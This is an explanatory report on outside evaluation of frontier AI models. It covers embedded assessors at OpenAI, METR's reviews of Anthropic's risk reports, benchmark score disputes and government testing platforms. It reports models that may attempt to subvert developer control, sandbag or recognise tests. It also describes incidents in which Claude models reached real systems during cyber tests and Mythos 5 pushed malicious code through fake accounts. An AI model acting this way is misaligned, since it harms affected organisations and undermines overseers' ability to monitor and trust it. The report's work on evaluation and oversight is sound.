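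Evaluators working on site may accidentally see trade secrets, including ones unrelated to the assessment. The company can supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, restrict what they take home, and require a cooling-off period before they work for a competitor. But some protections would weaken the assessment. For example, an engineer is less likely to tell an evaluator that nobody reads the alarms if a manager is present.

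Evaluators who work for several developers could also carry knowledge from one to another, but working with several is part of what makes them useful. Apollo Research concedes that developers know their own training runs far better than outsiders can, but argues that an outside group can develop a different skill, recognising when models learn to scheme, and spread the work across companies. An outside group could also examine sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. That protects the secrets, but readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

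Some companies may worry more about what an honest evaluator would find. Evidence of misconduct could damage their reputation, and a court might force the evaluator to hand it over. Embedded assessments also take engineers' time away from building or fixing systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact person to reduce the time needed, but they don't estimate that time in their summary of the drawbacks and benefits.

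The evaluator may also come to depend on the company, which supplies the desks, data and computing power and decides whether to invite the evaluator back. An evaluator who hopes for deeper access next year has a reason to word this year's criticism gently, even if the company makes no threats and pays them nothing.

Supporters compare embedded evaluators to the inspectors who visit nuclear power plants, banks and meat factories. The comparison is helpful on security, since those industries also have secrets to protect. It is weaker on independence, because many of those inspectors have a legal right to enter, while AI evaluators mostly need an invitation. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires a yearly third-party audit of large developers' compliance with it, but the developers hire the auditors.

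### What independence requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, publishes a standard called AEF-1 (Stosz and colleagues, 2025) that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so the amount of access needed depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator may need only prompts to check whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but would need much more access to rule out sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues noted in their January paper on access levels that the standard doesn't specify when each method is necessary, so evaluators and developers can disagree about what is sufficient.

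In September 2026, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter that applies similar principles to evaluators inside companies. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Several signatories run organisations that could do the evaluations, so they stand to gain if companies agree.

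The signatories want evaluators to have the same relevant systems, data and tools as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and funding that will continue even if the findings are unflattering. Evaluators should have full editorial control, and companies shouldn't retaliate against them for choosing reasonable methods or drawing unwelcome conclusions. Evaluators should be open about their methods, their findings and the access they received. Companies could redact sensitive information, but only through a time-limited process and for specific reasons such as security or privacy.

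These conditions support each other. Editorial control means little if the company can remove the evidence, and a promise of access is hard to check if the evaluator can't report what the company refused.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI then published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, but a long delay could keep a finding from the public until after a model's release.

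On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The table combines the evaluators' announcements with the passages of OpenAI's page that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
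| Goodfire, which studies models' internals | Training runs, including debugging and alignment | Researchers embedded at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Checkpoints and records from that run; a separate assessment of monitoring has preliminary agreement |
| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests |

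The four arrangements give evaluators different degrees of independence. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but as a possible buyer, OpenAI differs from an ordinary host.

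Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or a misunderstanding. But if an engineer says a monitor was off for a week, and the logs don't prove it, OpenAI can keep the statement out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions, so readers at least know that something is missing.

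Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives enough detail to compare its terms with the open letter, which Transluce's chief executive signed.

| Condition in the letter | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
| Independence from the company | No payment from OpenAI, which does provide computing, devices and workspace; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | OpenAI has agreements with three other organisations |
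| Openness, with narrow redactions | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information |
| Protection from retaliation | None listed |
| Access like that of privileged employees | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |

The redaction term is much broader than the letter recommends, because almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. A more serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will examine at least one of them. Those models are a large part of the reason for embedding evaluators.

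Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. This gives people outside the company's management a chance to act, though outsiders may not learn whether they did. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. It will also use AEF-1 to document the terms of the assessment, so readers can judge the assessment by those terms as well as its findings.

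Transluce says its access isn't comparable to the "employee-level" access Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the programme as much more restrictive than he had promised. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale had warned the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. Mowshowitz welcomes the work, since nobody forced OpenAI to invite these groups, but doesn't think it fulfils Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027, but haven't settled the details.

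### Access is not yet evidence

An evaluator who works inside a developer's offices and can read many transcripts must still show that the transcripts support a conclusion. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results of such access useful. One approach, proposed in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is for evaluators to try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. An evaluator who instead looks for anything worrying may find real faults, but if the report lists none, readers can't tell which problems it rules out.

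One of the claims Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Suppose an evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no attempts. If *n* random cases contain no examples, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here that is 0.1%, so if the company had run ten million agent tasks, there could have been up to 10,000 attempts. The calculation assumes that the evaluator would recognise every attempt.

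To support the claim, the evaluator would need a monitor that checks every run and a measurement of how often it misses an attempt. They could plant 100 known attempts among ordinary transcripts and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 95, its detection rate for attempts of that kind is roughly 95%. A model might still try something nobody thought to plant, and the test would be misleading if some agents ran on machines the monitor doesn't cover. The evaluator therefore needs a full list of the company's systems as well as transcripts.

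Good evidence may also fail to change what a developer does. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on development decisions. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer make a named senior employee responsible for its response and publish which recommendations it will adopt. Under their proposal, serious unresolved problems would go to the board and, as the practice matures, to a government body if other oversight fails.

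### Testing without an invitation

Embedded evaluators agree on terms with the company in advance. Researchers who test a public product without permission may violate the company's terms of use, especially if they get around safeguards, and the company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. The signatories of the open letter also want companies to give independent researchers broader access, but the protections from retaliation they list cover only embedded evaluators.

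American law gives uninvited testers partial protection. Under a Justice Department policy in place since 2022, prosecutors should not charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing. Because it concerns security flaws, it also may not cover someone who studies whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

Researchers also asked for an exemption from the copyright rules against bypassing technical protections, so that they could test AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024, as the Copyright Office had advised. The office concluded that the main obstacle was the companies' control over accounts on their own services, and that an exemption wouldn't change this. The next regular review of these exemptions is due in 2027.

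Companies can voluntarily promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow their rules. These promises are often called safe harbours. Software companies have long made them to people who report security flaws, and in 2024 a large group of AI researchers asked AI developers to make similar promises for good-faith research on safety, bias and other harms. A safe harbour would have to cover account closures as well as lawsuits, because a researcher who loses access halfway through a study can't finish it or repeat the results. If the company writes the rules, it can also exclude tests it doesn't want researchers to run.

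## How do outside tests relate to developers' own testing?

Researchers who test a public product without an invitation see only what customers see. By the time the product is public, the developer has usually been testing the model for months, starting partway through training. Much of what anyone knows about a new model comes from these internal tests. Outside evaluators are most useful where the developer lacks relevant knowledge or has a reason to prefer a particular result.

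### What each side has

| | Developer | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model | Every checkpoint, with or without safeguards | Usually one near-final version, or the public product |
| Computing power | Its own chips | Whatever the evaluator can pay for or the developer provides |
| Knowledge of the model | Training data, known faults, best settings | What the developer shares |
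| Records of use | Transcripts from training, staff and customers | A selection, if any |
| Tasks | Often familiar to the people who train the model | Can be new to the developer |
| Specialist knowledge | Experts it can hire | State evaluators may also draw on classified information |
| Comparison | Rivals' public products | Sometimes several companies' unreleased models |
| Interest in the result | Gains from a good one | Depends on who pays and who grants access |

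Developers have far more records of their models' behaviour than outside testers do. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cyber tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, but that search left some transcripts out. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missing transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. At one minute each, reviewing those would take a person about 77 years of full-time work. The wider search found no other incident as serious.

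No outside evaluator could have run that search without Anthropic's files. But Anthropic might not have run it if it hadn't been preparing material for METR, so an outsider can improve a developer's testing just by asking to see it.

Evaluators also depend on the developer for facts that no test would reveal. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model and its training. The answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). This is a reasonable way to fill a gap, but the outside result then depends partly on the developer's answers being accurate.

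Comparing companies should be one of outside evaluators' main strengths, since no developer can test its rivals' unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR assess the risk from AI agents they used internally, but METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. That may have made it easier for the companies to take part, but it lost some of the value of having one evaluator assess all four.

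### From training to release

A developer can test a model throughout training and again before its own staff start using it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, includes a section on the company's review before internal use. Outsiders have mostly started testing just before public release, although the new embedded evaluators at OpenAI will see earlier checkpoints. After release, the developer watches how customers use the product, and anyone with an account can test it.

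AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British institute's first year or so, suggested testing whenever the risk might have changed, which need not be at a release. The risk could change when a model overtakes the previous best during training, when the developer adds a tool such as web search, or when someone outside the company discovers a new way to get past safeguards.

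The institute also divided its testing into tiers, so that a worrying result from a quick test would lead to a more thorough one.

| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report |
| Standard | Tailor the setup to the model, develop new attacks and use some expert testers | One to two weeks |
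| Elevated | Have experts attack the model at length, and sometimes measure how much it helps people with a task | Several weeks |

The tiers save work, but a model that wrongly passes the light tier may never reach the others. AISI said it was an open question how far quick tests can replace slow ones. It later had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is barely enough time for the light tier.

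### Repeating a result: o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 could solve 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored about 2% at most. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, released its own result for o3 on 18 April 2025, a score of about 10%. Both scores are now out of date, since Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts puts the best FrontierMath score at 94%, but the reasons for the gap between the two o3 scores still apply to newer models.

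Both figures could have been correct. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a lot of computation per question. OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, according to Dataconomy. The public o3 was also a different version from the one OpenAI had shown in December, tuned for product use and with less computing power. Epoch AI added that OpenAI might have used a better harness, and that OpenAI's result came from an older set of 180 problems while its own came from a newer set of 290.

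The change in questions probably can't explain the whole gap. Suppose the larger set included all 180 older problems and o3 failed every new one. If it solved 25% of the older problems, or 45, it would still score about 16% on the full set of 290. The remaining drop to 10% would have to come from the model, the settings, the harness or chance.

The 25% figure was the right one for judging what OpenAI's technology could do at great expense, but customers deciding whether to use o3 needed the 10% figure. OpenAI's announcement was misleading mainly because many people took the higher figure to describe the product they would get.

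OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, but this became public only when OpenAI announced o3's record score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI, which wrote the problems with help from more than 60 mathematicians, acknowledged that it should have been more open about the arrangement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions, and can see all of them and their solutions, except the solutions to a held-out set of 50. OpenAI's competitors did not have this access.

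Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. The public o3's low score is mild evidence that it didn't, because a model that had memorised hundreds of solutions should have solved far more than 10% of the problems. But a company can benefit from questions without training on them, such as by using them to choose between checkpoints. The held-out set could reveal wholesale memorisation but would not easily reveal a modest advantage, because with only 50 questions, a score of 10% has a standard error of about four points.

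Epoch AI published a result that embarrassed its funder, which counts in its favour. It could have avoided much of the suspicion by disclosing the funding when it launched the benchmark.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of developers' scores with outside scores across many models in 2025 or 2026. The known cases aren't a fair sample, because people write about discrepancies and ignore results that match. They also don't show that one side is usually right. The outside score was lower than the developer's both for o3 on FrontierMath and for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, where the official harness deleted the model's reasoning. Epoch AI's outside score for o3 was closer to what users got, but the developer's score for GPT-5.6 Sol was probably closer. A proper study would take a random sample of developers' published scores and repeat each test twice, once with the developer's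 settings and once with settings the outsiders chose beforehand.

### Adding tests the developer lacks

Repeating a company's test can't show what the company failed to test. Government evaluators are well placed to look for such gaps, particularly in national security, where the relevant knowledge may be classified. An AI company can't easily judge whether its model has revealed a classified detail about nuclear weapons, because its staff aren't supposed to know it. Anthropic therefore had specialists from the US National Nuclear Security Administration test Claude, starting in 2024, and later worked with them on a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations.

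Besides contributing secret knowledge, governments can find weaknesses for developers to fix. In 2025, the British institute began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse before the release of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser for its user. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of its safeguards and a model that didn't refuse requests. By September, the institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to changes in the product. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, also had early access to ChatGPT Agent. When it later tested the released system, it found two security flaws that an attacker could combine with a trick on the model itself to take over a user's session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

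OpenAI has its own security staff, but the American team combined expertise in ordinary software security and in fooling AI agents. A developer can miss a weakness that takes both to find if different teams check the software and the model.

Developers usually learn more about individual faults than about overall safety from outside tests. In its early lessons, AISI noted that its expert testers generally tried each scenario only once, and that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of hacking. A model that does poorly in one area may therefore do well in another. The institute also thought the science was too immature for outside testers to certify that a system was safe.

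To decide which tests to add, the institute tries to work backwards from a possible harm. If the worry is that an inexperienced person could attack a company's network, the prompts should resemble what such a person would write. The best check is to compare people using the model with people using only existing tools such as internet search. These studies take too long to run for every danger, so evaluators use them to learn what level of ability should cause concern. They then test for that level with quicker automatic tests.

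### Testing each other's models

Developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI ran its internal safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic ran its own on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies tested models that were already public, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed, and published their findings on 27 August.

Each company found strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. OpenAI reported that the Claude models were good at following the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but not as good as o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved at least as well as the Claude models on most of Anthropic's tests.

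The results on factual questions show why it matters who designs a test. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Suppose a cautious model answers 30 questions out of 100 and gets 10 of them wrong, while a bold model answers 90 and gets 40 wrong. The cautious model gives 20 right answers and the bold one gives 50. The two are equally useful if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If it does more harm than that, the cautious model is better, and if it does less, the bold one is. A developer that has trained its models to be cautious will probably also write tests that favor caution. These choices become easier to see when a rival runs different tests.

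A rival has the computing power, experienced staff and private tests that many non-profit evaluators lack. It also has a motive to find faults. OpenAI was a third-party evaluator of Claude by the plain definition, but hardly anyone would call it disinterested. But two companies that expect to test each other again may instead prefer to be polite. The arrangement also depends on goodwill. Shortly before publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in a dispute over its terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety tests.

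The exercise came too late to affect the release of any of the models. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4.1. To influence a release, the companies would have to show each other unfinished models, which they have strong commercial reasons not to do.

### Reviewing the developer's evidence

An outsider can also leave the testing to the developer and check whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. This is useful when the outsider can't reproduce the evidence, as with months of internal monitoring.

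In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work or otherwise contribute to a catastrophe, together with a review by its own staff and one by METR. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR had seen drafts and non-public evidence, and that both organisations revised their texts during the process. These revisions probably improved the report, but readers saw less of the original disagreement.

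METR's later reviews have criticized the evidence more than the conclusions. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but considered several of the supporting claims weak. METR was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a disaster.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own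 tests. An outsider who checks only the developer's argument can therefore reach a different conclusion from one who also has independent evidence.

The October 2026 review concerned a much larger document, Anthropic's August risk report. In the report's section on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that serious undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm from the misalignment it knows about. From these claims, it concludes that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July.

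In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

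The conclusion rests mainly on the system's limited ability, which is the least durable reason for reassurance, so it may no longer hold after the next big improvement. If the safeguards were the main reason, a more capable successor might still be safe.

It also rests on how capable the models are, which outside tests struggle to measure. By June 2026, METR (2026) had tested Mythos 5, one of the models the risk report covers, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit to its abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the existing trend and probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic.

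Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. The examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public report would therefore tend to trust the monitoring too much, and they couldn't have known this until METR told them. The reviewers couldn't share the examples, so readers still can't judge how serious the weaknesses were.

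The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that they relied only on the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions when Anthropic checked the text.

METR got much deeper access for its next assessment, which asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other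 developers move faster. Because of the redactions, readers could check less of the reasoning behind METR's opinion, even though deeper access had made that opinion better informed.

Two teams can study the same behaviour in detail and still explain it differently. After Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project during British tests, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both investigated, and both found it the most aggressive of the models they compared. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training could explain the improvement, which would reflect well on the developer, but the institute suspected that newer models more often recognise that they are in a test. If only Anthropic had investigated, the public might have heard much less about that possibility.

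### How developers shape outside tests

A developer can affect an outside result by advising on the setup, without altering the data. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI said it was giving evaluators specific guidance on how to get the best performance from its models. It also asked them to run at least a baseline in Codex instead of testing only through a bare connection to the model.

The case for taking this advice is strong. Many customers will use the model in Codex, so a test without it may measure a product that few people use. The developer also knows which settings work, as the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 showed. In tests for dangerous abilities, the advice even goes against the developer's short-term interest, because a stronger setup makes the model look more dangerous and could delay its release.

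The argument against taking developers' advice on outside tests is that a company has little reason to be equally helpful about every test. It gains from pointing out a bad setting that lowers its score on a famous benchmark, but not from pointing out one that makes its safeguards look stronger than they are. Advice can also distort a comparison if one company sends engineers to help and another only sends a link to its manual. And if an evaluator keeps adjusting the setup until the developer is satisfied, the developer is in effect deciding when to stop.

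Evaluators can keep most of the benefit by settling on their own setup before they hear from the developer, then running the test again with the setup the developer recommends. If they publish both scores and the advice they received, readers can see how much the advice changed the score. The extra runs cost money, but OpenAI's request for a baseline allows them, because OpenAI asks for Codex only as a minimum and evaluators can use other harnesses too.

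Payment and choice of evaluator are harder problems, since developers usually decide whom to invite. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money or operations. Besides METR, Anthropic has chosen SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which is also a commercial partner. In December 2025, Accenture set up a business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 staff to use Claude. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but its consultants will find Claude easier to sell if the assessments are favourable.

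METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Critics worry more about its social ties. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

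METR's reviews are some evidence against the claim that it is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. A reviewer that close would be unlikely to report, as METR did, that the company had miscounted its own survey or might have crossed a warning threshold. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all five of its reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, though this may be because the risk was low each time. To test whether closeness affected METR's conclusions, Anthropic could give the same files to a second reviewer with no ties to either organisation and see whether it reached the same conclusion.

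Gyges's point about authority would still hold even then. A bank supervisor can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR can only publish its opinion, under terms it has agreed with the company.

### What obliges developers to use outsiders

Most outside testing began as a voluntary arrangement, and in late 2026 the obligations are still weak.

| Source | What it asks for | Main limits |
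|---|---|---|
| Safety commitments and companies' own frameworks | Developers consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | The company decides what is appropriate |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation of the most capable general-purpose models | Signing is voluntary, and the code allows exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly outside audit of large developers' compliance with the law | The developer hires the auditor, who need not test a model |
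| White House accord of September 2026 | Work with outside auditors or evaluators | Voluntary |

The phrase "as appropriate" comes from the commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, in which they promised to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly provides for outside tests of dangerous abilities if the company decides that a release warrants them and if they are available and feasible. A company can comply with such a framework without ever inviting outside testers.

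The European code is firmer and requires companies that sign it to have independent outsiders evaluate any model that could pose large-scale risks, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked for qualified evaluators early and couldn't find any. In the latter case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the AI Act. The Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, in which case the developer doesn't choose the evaluator.

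The Illinois audit serves a different purpose from a test. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test it had promised, on schedule and with proper records, without assessing whether the tests were any good. METR's objection to Anthropic's staff survey was about quality, since Anthropic had carried out the survey but METR thought it proved very little.

According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the White House accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could presumably keep that pledge with either an audit of its procedures or tests of its models. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before those standards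 are settled.

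## Which platforms do governments run, and who controls them?

Governments can also test AI systems themselves instead of relying on auditors that developers hire. Their platforms serve different purposes, and some don't compare systems at all. NIST, the US standards agency, runs a closed comparison called AITE and has piloted ARIA, which studies what happens when people use AI applications. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for US federal agencies, runs USAi, where civil servants can try commercial models. Singapore offers a free testing toolkit, Moonshot, and an assurance sandbox that brings companies together with specialist testers. Every EU country must set up a regulatory sandbox for supervised trials.

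| Platform | Who brings the system | Where it runs | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITE | Any developer that accepts the rules | NIST's closed testbed | Every result, with the submitter's name |
| ARIA pilot | Five organisations | With its owner; NIST sends inputs over an API | A report on the procedure |
| USAi | GSA, which chooses the vendors' models | A government cloud platform | General announcements; agencies get the usage data |
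| Moonshot | Whoever runs the toolkit | Wherever the tester installs it | Whatever the tester releases |
| Singapore's assurance sandbox | A company that uses AI in a product | As the company and its tester agree | General lessons and case studies |
| EU regulatory sandboxes | A provider that applies to take part | As the provider and the authority agree | The exit report, if both of them consent |

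### Unseen data and real users

AITE tries to prevent contamination by keeping its test data away from developers. Volunteers submit models that fit its interface, and NIST tests them all with the same data and metrics. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the agency protects the models and data it receives as "controlled unclassified information", a government category for sensitive material that isn't secret. Developers still have to trust NIST with their models, which they wouldn't have to do with an enclave.

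The first three tasks are for models that can interpret images as well as text. One concerns quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. The other two concern variants in the human genome and recognising events that matter for public safety. NIST scheduled the first tests for August 2026. Organisations can contribute data as well as models, so a genetics laboratory could supply its own examples and learn which models handle them best without running the test itself.

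NIST posts the results of every submitted system and names the organisation behind it, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*. A company that entered ten variants would have ten public scores, so it couldn't publish only the luckiest one, as it could on Arena. But a company that expects a poor result has a reason not to enter.

NIST warns that scores on so few tasks may not carry over to new data, and says its reports don't endorse any product. In the first of four planned phases, it is accepting very few outside models and tests while it works out the procedure. AITE therefore can't yet give a broad comparison of AI systems.

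ARIA tests whole applications at three levels. In model testing, testers check whether the application does what it is supposed to do. In red teaming, they try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it much as they would in ordinary life. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations and three scenarios, called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. In TV Spoilers, an application should be able to discuss a television series without giving away the plot.

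The testers filled in questionnaires, and annotators labelled the conversations. NIST then combined these measurements in a "measurement tree", in which each branch summarises the ones below it. If a meal planner scores 0.9 in model testing, 0.4 in red teaming and 0.8 in field testing, the average is 0.7 and the minimum is 0.4, and either could be the overall score. The tree doesn't show which is right, but a reader can follow the branches down to the poor red-teaming result.

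The pilot mainly produced a method. Seven applications are too few to show how AI products generally behave, and organisations that volunteer for a first trial probably aren't typical. NIST has also drafted a more general framework, called "TEVV-Athlon", for assembling such assessments from different tests and tools.

### Trying models before buying them

The US General Services Administration (GSA) launched USAi in August 2025 as a free service that let federal staff chat with models, generate code and summarise documents. For the initial six-month trial, GSA signed agreements with partner agencies and set up a dedicated environment for each.

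The staff who test the models would also use them, and they test them on work much like their own. Their conclusions should therefore apply to real use better than a typical benchmark's results do. However, staff who can see a model's name may favour one they already know. GSA also gives agencies usage dashboards, but frequent use of a model doesn't show that its answers are correct.

In March 2026, GSA announced that NIST's CAISI would help it choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal work. The two also promised guidelines and checklists for other agencies. The announcement doesn't commit them to publishing any comparison of the models they test, so companies and the public may learn little from these taxpayer-funded tests.

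GSA decides which models agencies can compare. The first models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and an official told FedScoop that GSA would act as a "curator of sorts". On 27 February 2026, GSA removed Anthropic from both USAi and its main purchasing schedule because President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology. GSA also cited national security, but it did not cite a test result.

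A federal court paused the directive on 26 March, and GSA then withdrew its announcement and restored access. For about a month, an agency comparing models on USAi would have had to leave out a leading supplier. Excluding it made some sense for procurement, since agencies have little reason to test a product they aren't allowed to buy. But you can't infer anything about a model's quality from its absence from USAi.

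Agencies now also have to pay for the platform. Will (2026) reported in September, in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, that GSA had introduced a platform fee and would pass on usage costs. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026) quotes GSA's argument that the fee is justified because GSA takes care of the "boring" work of acquisition and testing. Without that help, agencies may spend months getting a system approved and then repeat one another's trials. But an agency that gives five models the same tasks now pays for five sets of answers, so it may be tempted to compare fewer models.

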